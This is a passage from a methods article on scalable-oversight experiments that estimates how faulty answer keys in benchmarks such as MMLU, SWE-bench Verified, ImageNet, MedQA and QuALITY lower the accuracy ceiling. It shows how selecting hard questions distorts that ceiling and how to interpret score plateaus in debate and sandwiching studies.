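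The ceiling depends on the types of fault as well as their overall rate, so a fault rate of 6.49% does not mean a ceiling of 93.5%. Gema and colleagues reported each type separately, so we can apply the accuracy losses for a four-option test, again assuming that a perfect overseer guesses when it has no reason to prefer an option.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Cost per question | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
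| The key marks a wrong option | 1.42% | 1 | 1.42 |
| No option is right | 0.62% | 3/4 | 0.47 |
| More than one option is right | 1.54% | 1/2 | 0.77 |
| The question or its options are unclear | 2.91% | 0 to 3/4 | 0 to 2.18 |

(The third row assumes that exactly two options are right.) The total loss is between 2.7 and 4.8 points, which puts the ceiling for all of MMLU between about 95% and 97%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unclear questions. Some are easy to answer despite clumsy wording, while others refer to an equation or passage that the reader can't see.

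In virology, the mix of faults would lower a perfect overseer's score much more. The key marked a wrong option on 33 of the 100 questions, often simple ones, and Gema and colleagues suspect an error in how the compilers converted the source textbook. Those 33, together with the questions that have no right option or more than one, would lower the ceiling to about 62%, before any loss from unclear wording. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the highest-scoring language models in their comparison, got 60% on the whole sample and 93% on the sound questions. In business ethics, by contrast, auditors found no wrong keys and faulted 14 of the 100 questions, all for unclear wording.

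The auditors sometimes disagreed, which adds uncertainty that the sampling interval does not include. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five of the more error-prone subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a question had any fault, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. If two annotators each fault about 57 of 100 virology questions, a kappa of 0.67 means that they disagree on about 16 of the 100.

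The Tamil speech dataset, whose labels record whether a telephone speaker has finished talking, offers a smaller example in which the auditor's own mistakes are visible. The two sources of evidence agreed on 62.3% of the test clips and disagreed on the rest, so the weighted label accuracy is

0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The auditor heard each of the 197 sampled clips once, without seeing its label. Santhoshkumar reports that three of the auditor's verdicts were wrong. Seven language models had labelled the same clips, and on these three they all disagreed with the auditor in the same direction. When the auditor replayed the three clips, the models were right.

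Three mistakes in 197 is 1.5%, about half the 2.9% label error rate that the audit was trying to measure. Correcting them helps, but checking the clips where all seven models disagree with the listener catches only some of the listener's mistakes. It misses any clip that misled both the listener and at least one model.

An earlier stage of the same project shows why an overall rate can mislead. Santhoshkumar first labeled the clips by rule. A clip counted as "finished" if the other person then took over the conversation, and "unfinished" if the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript. The blind listener agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels and 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. A reader who saw only the combined rate of 70.1% couldn't tell that the "finished" labels were nearly all correct while the "unfinished" ones were less accurate than a coin toss.

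A random audit is the right choice if the experimenter plans to publish a ceiling. Dividing the audit into groups is worthwhile if the experimenter has reason to expect a larger share of wrong keys in some groups than in others, for example because the keys came from different sources or because annotators disagreed about some of them.

### Checking only suspicious items

Most keys in a random sample are right, so auditors spend most of their time confirming correct keys. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to direct auditors to the likely errors.

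*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known early study of this kind, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For each set, the researchers trained a model to predict the labels of items it had not seen, and flagged the items where the model was most confident that the given label was wrong. Paid online workers then reviewed flagged items, with five workers to each item. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported it. On average across the ten sets, about half of the flagged items counted as errors.

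The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the procedure flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors, or about 6% of the set.

Those figures count only errors among the flagged items. To find out what the procedure had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of flagged and unflagged ImageNet images together. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers. They judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, which was close to the workers' own figure, but they also rejected 16% of the unflagged labels. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so

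0.89 × 16% ≈ 14%

of all ImageNet labels were errors that the procedure had not found. Adding these to the original 6% gives about 20%, more than three times the first estimate. A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but there were so many unflagged images that most of the errors were among them.

A perfect overseer would lose fewer than 20 points, though, because in more than half of the additional errors, both the given label and another label fitted the picture, as when a photograph shows two objects. Such images are like questions with two defensible answers.

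Newer methods identify faulty questions more accurately. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes one that guides experts to likely problems in nine tests of language models, with a first pass by a language model to save human effort. Up to 84% of the questions it picked out were faulty. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a post on the same work, distinguishes between ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems. A grading problem occurs, for example, when the right answer is "$4.00" and the scoring program accepts only "4". Grading problems of this kind don't arise when overseers pick from marked options, but when overseers write their own answers, they lower the accuracy ceiling in the same way as wrong keys.

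Language models working alone have been less reliable at this task. Gema and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to identify the faulty MMLU questions. With passages retrieved from the web, Claude 3 Opus found up to 84% of the faulty questions but also raised many false alarms. Its best score was 41.9 on F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms. These models date from 2024, and later ones should do better. With any model, the share of flags that are correct does not measure how many faults were missed, so the search gives only a minimum for e until somebody also checks a random sample of the unflagged questions.

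### An audit of commonly failed items

Researchers can also look for wrong keys by having an expert work through the questions on which every capable overseer was marked wrong. Such a question either is very hard or has a wrong key, and the expert can usually tell which. This is slow, because these questions are often the most difficult in the set.

A large recent example from programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault in a program and has to repair it. The answer key is a set of tests that the model can't see, and the repair counts as correct if it passes them. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the developers wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

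OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

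In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests only accepted solutions written in a particular way. In one problem, the task was to write a program that recognises type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single missing solution to an equation, but the tests came from a fix for three faults, so models that fixed only the described fault failed on the other two. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

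The published percentages allow an estimate for the whole set:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

82/500 = 16.4%

A programmer who always wrote a correct repair would therefore be expected to score no more than about 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of those it left unsolved.

The figure of 16.4% is a lower bound because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems. o3 could solve those consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct ones. A model may also have passed a faulty test because it had seen the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact problem text for some of the tasks, which shows that those tasks were in the models' training data. Some tests may also be too lenient and accept repairs that don't work. An audit of failed items would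 miss these errors because models pass those tests.

Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept only 500. At least one in six of those 500 was still faulty. Experts who read a faulty problem and its tests will often find them reasonable, and the fault becomes obvious only when a correct solution fails the tests.

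OpenAI has since done a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Reviewers again worked from the models' attempts and the records of how they had failed.

Oversight researchers can copy this method directly by listing the questions that most judges got wrong under the best protocol and having experts check those keys first. The search is efficient, but it misses questions where most judges share the question writer's misconception, because their answers match the wrong key. As with the software searches, checking a small random sample of the remaining questions lets researchers estimate how many wrong keys were missed.

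As an illustration, suppose that engineers had also checked a random 60 of the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and had found 3 of them faulty. Those problems make up 72.4% of the set, so the combined estimate would be

0.276 × 59.4% + 0.724 × 5% = 20%

A count of 3 in 60 has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 14%, so the overall rate could lie between about 18% and 26%. The 60 additional checks would raise the estimate by less than 4 points, but they would give it an upper limit, which the audit of failed problems could not provide.

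## How selecting hard questions lowers or raises the ceiling

A wrong answer key makes even a good answer fail, so audits of failed questions find many wrong keys. Selecting questions for an oversight experiment can concentrate wrong keys in the same way. Researchers need questions that overseers can't answer alone, so they seldom use a whole dataset. They keep questions that a model or a group of non-experts got wrong, questions that experts confirmed, or questions that meet both conditions. A published error rate, such as the 6.49% that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, describes the dataset before this selection. The rate among the selected questions can be several times higher or many times lower.

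### Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 questions, 50 of them miskeyed. Researchers run a model on all of them and keep the ones where its answer doesn't match the key. The model fails on 20% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, which is 190. It fails on 95% of the miskeyed ones, because it rarely picks the particular wrong answer that the key lists. That adds 47.5 on average, and the miskeyed share of the kept set is

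47.5 / (190 + 47.5) = 20%

If each miskeyed question costs a perfect overseer one point, the ceiling falls from 95% in the pool to 80% in the kept set.

Selection multiplies the odds that a question is miskeyed by the ratio of the two failure rates. Here the odds start at 5 to 95 and the ratio is 95/20, or 4.75, so the odds after selection are 1 to 4. The next table applies this rule to filters of different strengths, each starting from a pool with 5% wrong keys.

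| Filter | Fails on correctly keyed questions | Fails on miskeyed questions | Miskeyed share of kept set | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, four options | 75% | 75% | 5% | 95% |
| Weak model | 50% | 95% | 9% | 91% |
| Model in the example | 20% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Strong model | 5% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Near-perfect model | 1% | 95% | 83% | 17% |

A more accurate filter does more damage, because it removes more of the questions with correct keys and almost none of those with wrong keys. Researchers who switch to a newer model to keep their test difficult may therefore end up with a set in which most keys are wrong. Filtering with non-experts who are close to guessing does little harm.

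Recent audits of failures on text questions fit this pattern. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading models' answers on six physics tests. They attributed 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the tests, such as incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. The models were already strong, with GPT-5.6 Sol solving more than 90% of the problems in every corrected subset in at least one of four attempts.

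*KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models on Korean tests, sorted 5,808 incorrect responses by cause. It traced only 342, about 6%, to defective questions and attributed 3,422 to missing or misremembered knowledge. Most of the difference is probably because models that still get many sound questions wrong add many real mistakes to the failure set.

### Failure screens in image tests

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, made the most detailed measurement of this effect, using the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which two separate teams had already relabelled by hand. Guo treated one relabelling as the truth, by which 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and repeated the main analyses with the other. Guo then used public image classifiers as filters, varying how many had to fail for an image to be kept and how many crops of each image they saw, and counted the wrong labels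 among the images kept by each filter.

A single classifier failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind of image that such a screen is meant to find, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name.

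Guo summarises a screen with the formula

θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors, π is the share in the whole set, c is the fraction of all mislabelled images that survive and f is the fraction of all images that survive. For the screen of 66 classifiers, the published figures imply that c is about 0.21 and f about 0.038:

0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 0.61

Screening removed roughly four in five mislabelled images, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the key. But it also removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images, so most of the remaining labels were wrong. Across the screens, each time the share of images kept fell by half, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4.

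That figure predicted the results for new classifiers on the same images with a mean error of 2.4 percentage points, but it did worse on other images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were mislabelled, compared with a prediction of 46%. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, only 0.8% of labels are wrong, yet about half of the images left after the strictest filtering were mislabelled. Guo attributes this to the best CIFAR-10 classifiers hardly ever missing a correctly labelled image, like the near-perfect model in the table. An experimenter therefore can't use the ImageNet curve for a set of exam questions, and has to check a sample of the questions left after filtering.

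The correct labels are uncertain, since the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Using the second relabelling raises the 61% figure to 69%.

ImageNet-Hard is a published test built with a screen of this kind. Its compilers took images from seven datasets and kept those that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. About half of the test comes from ImageNet, so Guo could compare those images with the relabelling. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear verdict, none of the answers the test accepts was correct. A perfect classifier could therefore score at most about 68% on this half. The best of the 103 classifiers in the study scored 62.5%.

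Guo re-scored that classifier in two ways:

- Lenient scoring accepts the classes that the relabelling found and also keeps the original label. The score rises by 8 points, to 70.5%.
- Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the relabelling found, and leaves out images with no ImageNet class in them. On the remaining images, the score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance.

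Lenient scoring can only raise a model's score, because a model that repeats a wrong label keeps its credit. Under strict scoring, the classifier gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those previously marked right, because they named things that weren't in the picture. This means that its match rate on miskeyed items in the general formula was well above zero. Lenient scoring would have overstated the classifier's accuracy by several points.

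For images that nobody had relabelled, Guo used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On images from strict screens where the correct labels were known, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of its rejections were correct. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard itself, it found only 40% of the wrong labels and estimated the error rate at 17%, when it was 32%.

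On ImageNet-A, another test built from classifier failures, the judges rejected 4% of the labels. A human volunteer who had not seen their verdicts rejected the labels of 14 images, 10% of those the volunteer could decide. The judges had rejected only one of those 14. The volunteer also made mistakes, missing 4 of 14 known errors in a control set, and marked 28% of all items unclear. Still, an AI audit of a filtered set seems likely to underestimate the error rate, and its accuracy on one kind of item is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

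The volunteer's 10% for ImageNet-A is no higher than the rate for ImageNet as a whole, even though the test began with a failure screen. Human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo found that annotators also disputed answers less often in AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models, than in an ordinary set (10.5% compared with 19.2%). AdVQA's compilers had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Neither case is a controlled test of cleaning, but both suggest that a careful human check after the filter can remove many of the errors it concentrates.

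### Clinicians and Adversarial MedQA

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduced several datasets for testing whether overseers can find errors in long answers. One of them, Adversarial MedQA, contains 319 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on United States medical practice. The researchers chose the questions so that an early version of GPT-4 would match the answer key on 20% of them, no better than guessing among five options. The model's answers therefore matched the key on 64 questions and differed from it on 255.

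Two clinicians answered each question without seeing the key, but they had the internet and the model's long answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question and gave the same answer on only 60.8% of the questions. Recchia and colleagues labeled as "unreliable" the 97 questions on which neither clinician matched the key, and called the other 222 "reliable". The clinicians agreed with each other even less often on the "reliable" questions, at 51.8%.

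It seems odd that the better questions should produce less agreement, but the published percentages show how it happens.

| Outcome | Questions (approximate) | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians matched the key | 115 | Reliable |
| Exactly one matched the key | 107 | Reliable |
| Both gave the same answer, different from the key's | 79 | Unreliable |
| Neither matched the key, and they differed from each other | 18 | Unreliable |

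A question is labelled "reliable" if at least one of the two clinicians matched the key. This rule keeps all 107 questions on which the clinicians split and removes the 79 on which they agreed on a different answer from the key's.

The answer keys for those 79 questions are the most suspect in the set. Choosing questions that GPT-4 failed should bring in wrong keys, and the subset sizes imply that GPT-4 had failed 95 of the 97 "unreliable" questions. But Recchia and colleagues give two other possible explanations. The questions may be hard, and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, where standards of practice differ from those the questions assume. In either case, two clinicians could agree and still be wrong by the exam's standard.

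The model's answers may also have influenced the clinicians. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who had answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who had split the second set of answers between them, showed no significant change. At least some of the earlier disagreement with the key probably arose because a clinician trusted a persuasive wrong answer.

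Low agreement therefore shows that the clinicians are a weak check on this key, but not how often the key is wrong. Assuming the unflagged keys are right, the ceiling for the full set would be about 70% if all 97 flagged keys were wrong and 100% if the clinicians were mistaken about all 97.

The evidence about the 222 remaining questions is better. In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to decide whether GPT-4's answers to these questions were correct or flawed. The best model scored 0.937 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false approvals. At that score, about 8 of the 222 verdicts differ from the key. A clinician who had not helped to build the set scored 0.548. If a large share of these keys were wrong, a model would be very unlikely to match them so closely unless it had learned the exam's answers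 in training. For this subset, the difficulty of the questions and differences in the clinicians' training seem to explain the clinicians' disagreement better than wrong keys do. Doctors who know United States practice and have not seen the model's answer still need to check the 97 excluded questions.

### Keeping the questions that validators confirm

Researchers can also select in the opposite direction, by asking people who should know the answer to work through each question and keeping the ones on which they match the key. Suppose 100 questions in a pool of 1,000 are miskeyed. Two validators answer every question, and each matches a right key 80% of the time and a wrong key 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both match on

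900 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 576 correctly keyed questions

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 miskeyed question

The miskeyed share drops from 10% to 1 in 577, or about 0.2%, and the ceiling rises from 90% to 99.8%.

This result depends heavily on the validators' independence. If they learned the same outdated rule as the question writer, they will match the same wrong keys. Suppose both match a wrong key 30% of the time. Then 30 miskeyed questions survive along with the 576 good ones, so the miskeyed share is 30/606, or about 5%. The filter has still halved the error rate, but the remaining rate is almost thirty times the one calculated under independence.

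Adding validators doesn't solve this problem. If the errors are independent, a third validator reduces the miskeyed share to about 0.02%. But if the 30 surviving miskeyed questions reflect a belief that every validator in the field holds, the third validator confirms them all and rejects another fifth of the good questions, which raises the share to 6%. A validator with different training, or one who has to cite a source for each answer, would help more.

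A looser rule keeps more sound questions but also lets through more miskeyed ones. Recchia and colleagues used such a rule for their "reliable" subset, keeping every question on which at least one of the two validators matched the key. If the validators' errors are independent, 864 sound questions and 19 miskeyed ones survive this rule. The miskeyed share is then about 2%, compared with 0.2% under the stricter rule. But the stricter rule discards 36% of the sound questions, and these will mostly be the hardest ones, which an oversight experiment most needs.

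GPQA's compilers selected its diamond set for agreement between experts and the key. Recchia and colleagues later hired specialists, most of them with doctorates, to review worked solutions to the set's 198 questions. The team marked 7 questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. That is 3.5%, compared with 30% for Adversarial MedQA. The GPQA check was less demanding, because its reviewers started from a solution that argued for the keyed answer, but the difference is still in the direction we would expect from how the two sets were selected.

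### How the debate studies chose their questions

The debate experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. used questions from QuALITY-HARD, a subset of the QuALITY reading test. These questions were selected because one group answered them incorrectly and another group agreed on the answers.

Pang and colleagues used a speed test as the failure filter, to exclude questions that a reader could answer by skimming or searching for a word. Five workers read each question and its four options, then had 45 seconds to look through the story. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong.

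Both teams applied an agreement filter, keeping only the hard questions on which the answers of all readers without a time limit matched the key. Michael and colleagues also required these readers to have marked the question as needing more than one or two sentences of context, so that a debater couldn't settle it with a single quotation. Khan and colleagues required the readers to have rated the answer as unambiguous.

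In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 questions are miskeyed. The speed test keeps the questions that most hurried readers fail. If those are half of the correctly keyed questions and 80% of the miskeyed ones, 475 good questions and 40 miskeyed ones remain, and the error rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. The agreement filter then keeps the questions whose keys the unhurried readers unanimously confirm. If they confirm 70% of the good questions and 5% of the miskeyed ones, about 333 good and 2 miskeyed remain, an error rate of 0.6%. If a shared misreading leads them to confirm 30% of the miskeyed questions, 12 of those remain and the rate is 3.5%. In both cases the agreement filter more than offsets the increase from the speed test.

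The unhurried readers' votes also helped determine QuALITY's answer key, so the agreement filter is not an independent check on it. A plainly wrong key can therefore pass the filter only if every reader made the same mistake. This should be rare for careless slips, but it is quite possible when a story misleads its readers.

Ambiguous questions pass a unanimous vote more easily. If two options are equally defensible and each reader picks one of them at random, three readers will agree 25% of the time and five readers about 6% of the time. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the part of QuALITY with three unhurried readers per question and 41% from the part with five, so most of their questions had only the weaker, three-reader check. The requirement for more context may also have favoured questions that call for interpretation. Both effects could help explain why their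 debaters still found enough ambiguity to put the ceiling at about 92.5%, even though every question had passed a unanimous vote.

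## How to read a score that levels off below 100%

Once researchers have a ceiling for their questions, they can compare the overseers' scores with it. The scores often climb as the assistance improves and then flatten at around 90%. Readers can misinterpret such a curve in three ways.

When a score levels off below 100%, researchers may blame the overseers for every missing point and act on that diagnosis. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which debaters and judges reviewed the debates that had gone wrong. Such sessions are a sensible way to train judges when the answer key is right, but on a question with a wrong key they would teach a judge to distrust a sound argument.

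A team whose scores level off below 100% may conclude that the protocol has reached its limit. Suppose the team keeps improving its debaters, and each improvement halves the share of questions that the judge really gets wrong. The table shows the scores the team would see if the answer key had the two options swapped on 8% of the questions and the judge's errors were independent of the key's.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of recorded errors caused by wrong keys |
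|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.2% | 26% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 44% |
| 95% | 87.8% | 62% |
| 97.5% | 89.9% | 77% |
| 98.75% | 91.0% | 87% |

The judge's real errors fall from 20% to 1.25%, a factor of 16, while the recorded errors fall only from about 25% to 9%. A team that saw only the scores might well give up after the fourth row. This is false saturation, in which wrong answer keys make scores level off as if the overseers or the protocol had reached their limit.

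Readers may also wrongly conclude that protocols with similar scores near the ceiling are equally good. Under the same assumptions, a judge who is right 97% of the time scores 89.5%, and one who is right 99% of the time scores 91.2%. The better judge makes a third as many mistakes but scores only 1.7 percentage points higher. Researchers would need about 4,900 judgements per protocol, each on a different question, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With a perfect key, they would need about 760.

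Two protocols can get the same score even when one is clearly better. Suppose that judges under the first protocol get 97% of the correctly keyed questions right and never match a wrong key. Under the second, they get 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and match a quarter of the wrong keys. Both protocols score about 89%, but the judges' true accuracy is 97% under the first and 93% under the second.

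### A procedure for reading a plateau

Start by putting an interval on both the score and the ceiling. For a score s on n different questions, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

A ceiling estimated by auditing other questions from the same pool has its own standard error. The standard error of the gap between the score and the ceiling is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Suppose a judge scores 88% on 200 questions, and an audit of another 200 puts the ceiling at 93%. The standard errors are 2.3 and 1.8 points, so the gap of 5 points has a standard error of 2.9. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the judge could match a perfect overseer or fall far short of one.

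The next step is to find out how many of the overseer's recorded errors fall on questions with wrong keys. In this example, experts check the keys for the judge's 24 recorded errors, preferably without knowing what the judge answered. With a ceiling of 93%, a perfect judge would be marked wrong on 14 of 200 questions, so if the judge is good, the experts should find roughly 14 wrong keys among the 24. If they find only 3, either the ceiling is too low or the judge has been matching wrong keys.

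The next step is to rescore the overseer on only the questions whose keys the auditors have confirmed. This removes every faulty question, including any on which the overseer matched the wrong key. If the auditors check all 200 questions and find 14 faulty ones, 12 of which the overseer was marked wrong on, 186 questions remain. The overseer matched the key on 174 of those, or 93.5%, and the 12 it missed are its own errors.

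Interpreting the plateau is worthwhile only after that. If the rescored accuracy is close to 100%, the researchers need harder questions with a reliable answer key to learn more about the protocol. If it is well below 100%, the remaining errors come from the overseers, their assistants or the protocol, and the transcripts will usually show which. If the interval is too wide to tell, the researchers need more questions rather than more judgements on the same ones.

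### Assisted groups on MMLU and QuALITY

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people answered 100 questions from each of two tests, MMLU and QuALITY, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Four people answered every question. The researchers combined their answers by multiplying the probabilities implied by each person's stated confidence, so more confident people counted for more. The combined answers matched the key on 78% of the MMLU questions and 86% of the QuALITY questions, while the published expert figures were 90% and 93.5%. With 100 questions per test, the 95% intervals for the combined answers are about 69% to 85% for MMLU and 78% to 91% for QuALITY.

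Wrong keys explain little of the shortfall on MMLU. The faults that Gema and colleagues counted would lower a perfect overseer's score by 2.7 to 4.8 points, but the groups scored 22 points below 100%. The estimate may be somewhat off because it comes from MMLU's main test questions, whereas Bowman and colleagues drew their questions from its separate validation set. Their sample of 100 questions could also have more faults than average. But even a loss of 10 points would leave more than half of the shortfall unexplained.

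If the hypothesised 90% for a committee of experts is right, the committee would score about 86% to 88% against MMLU's key. Key errors would therefore account for 2 to 4 of the 12 points between the groups and the experts.

Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each test because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill. Without the model, these two did far better than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but thought the MMLU participant was unusually good at trivia and the QuALITY participant at speed-reading. If the MMLU participant did not cheat, one person working alone beat the assisted group by 6 points on a different sample of questions from the same test. That makes it unlikely that errors in the answer key held the group at 78%.

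On QuALITY, wrong keys could account for up to about half of the 14 points between the assisted participants and 100%, if they also caused most of the experts' 6.5-point shortfall. They explain almost none of the 7.5 points between the participants and the experts, because Pang and colleagues scored the experts against the same kind of key. That 7.5-point gap is about two standard errors, so chance may have contributed to it. The participants also had only five minutes per question, while the experts had no time limit.

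The groups' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, and they answered 81% and 88% of these correctly. They therefore made about 16 of their 22 MMLU errors and about 11 of their 14 QuALITY errors at maximum confidence. Well-calibrated groups would have made about one such error per test.

A confident error can mean that the model persuaded the participant of something false, or that the participant was right and the answer key was wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible. In one conversation, about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, the model wrongly dismissed authoritarian leadership in favour of democratic leadership, and the participant chose "Democratic". At the MMLU fault rates above, wrong keys would account for 2 to 4 of the 16 confident errors, so participants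 were probably wrong in at least 12. On QuALITY, wrong keys could account for about 6 of the 11. To find out how much wrong keys affected this experiment, an expert could start by checking these 27 questions, but would miss any question where participants gave the same wrong answer as the key.

The researchers showed participants the keyed answer after every question, which could have taught them patterns in the key. There is little sign that it did, since average accuracy improved by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

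### Human debaters and the 92.5% ceiling

Judges of human debates in the experiment of Michael and colleagues scored 84%, against a ceiling that the researchers estimated at 92.5% from the debaters' ratings. With 154 debates, the standard error of the score is

√(0.84 × 0.16/154) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points, so the gap of 8.5 points is nearly three standard errors wide. If the ceiling is right, chance is a poor explanation.

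The 154 debates covered only about 106 different questions. If debates on the same question always ended the same way, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the gap would be 2.4 standard errors. But Michael and colleagues found that the outcomes of repeated debates on one question varied about as much as outcomes in general (a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.13 overall), so 154 seems close to the right sample size.

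This check also gives evidence about the answer key. If the key swapped the options on a question, good judges would get that question wrong every time, and the variance within questions would fall. It did not fall, which suggests that few questions had swapped answers. The evidence is weak because few questions were repeated, and it doesn't rule out ambiguous questions, on which even good judges would disagree.

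Ambiguous questions also make the ceiling uncertain. It could be anywhere from 87% to 97%, depending on how often judges match the key on those questions, so the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 13 points, or from one to more than four standard errors. A larger sample of debates would not narrow the range of possible ceilings.

The researchers tagged wrongly judged debates by cause, often giving a debate more than one tag. The published percentages fit a total of 24 errors, 3 of which (13%) have the tag "Bad Question". A ceiling of 92.5% implies that even a perfect judge would have been marked wrong on about 12 debates, so the two analyses seem inconsistent.

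| Fault, according to the debaters' ratings | Debates a perfect judge would lose | Errors with a related tag |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed answer wrong (rated 1 or 2) | about 5 | 3 ("Bad Question") |
| Equally good answers (rated 3) | about 8 | up to 3 ("Focuses on semantics", "Correct answer is implicit") |

Much of the mismatch between the two analyses comes from differing definitions. Their results are close for plainly wrong keys, but most of the gap between the ceiling and 100% comes from ambiguous questions, which the "Bad Question" tag does not cover.

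The rest probably reflects the judges' instructions to work out which answer the question writer had marked, which can help them do better than chance on ambiguous questions. Individual ratings may also overstate the problem, since each debater rated the answer separately and one may have called a question disputable while the other thought the key was right.

If faulty questions caused only the 6 errors in the last column, a judge who made no other mistakes would have matched the key in 148 of 154 debates, or 96%. This figure is rough because it is based on so few errors, but it supports the researchers' suspicion that 92.5% is too low. The true gap is therefore more likely to be above 8.5 points than below.

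Rescoring also shows that the faulty answer key caused only a small part of the shortfall. Removing the 3 "Bad Question" debates raises the judges' score from 84% to 86%, and removing all 6 raises it to 88%. (Both figures are slightly high, because they still include any faulty questions on which the judge happened to match the key.) At least 18 errors remain, and most of them look avoidable. In 46% of all errors, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in such cases. Debate could therefore have scored higher than 84% on these questions.

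### 953 judgements on 47 questions

Khan and colleagues report that human judges matched the answer key 88% of the time in debates between language models, compared with 78% in consultancy. The experiment produced 953 judgements, about half of them on debates, but covered only 47 questions. The standard error of the debate score is somewhere between about 1.5 points, which assumes that every judgement is independent, and 4.7 points, which assumes that judges of the same question are either all right or all wrong.

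Repeated judgements of the same question help separate wrong keys from other causes of error. Combining the judges' votes on each question raised the debate score from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If wrong keys had caused every error, all the judges would have been marked wrong on the same five or six of the 47 questions, and combining their votes would have left the score at 88%. Most of the 12 missing points therefore came from errors that voting can average out, such as a judge's lapse of attention or a weak argument in one debate. Wrong keys can explain at most a couple of questions, unless the judges' combined votes matched some of those keys.

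The confident answers fit this reading. In the version of debate where judges read a finished transcript, dropping every judgement made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the judgements and raised accuracy to 94%. The dropped judgements must have been right about 77% of the time. A wrong key can cause a confident right answer to be marked wrong, but only 6% of the confident judgements were marked wrong, so at most 6% can be errors of this kind. The 94% does not estimate the ceiling, however, because judges tend to be confident about the easier questions.

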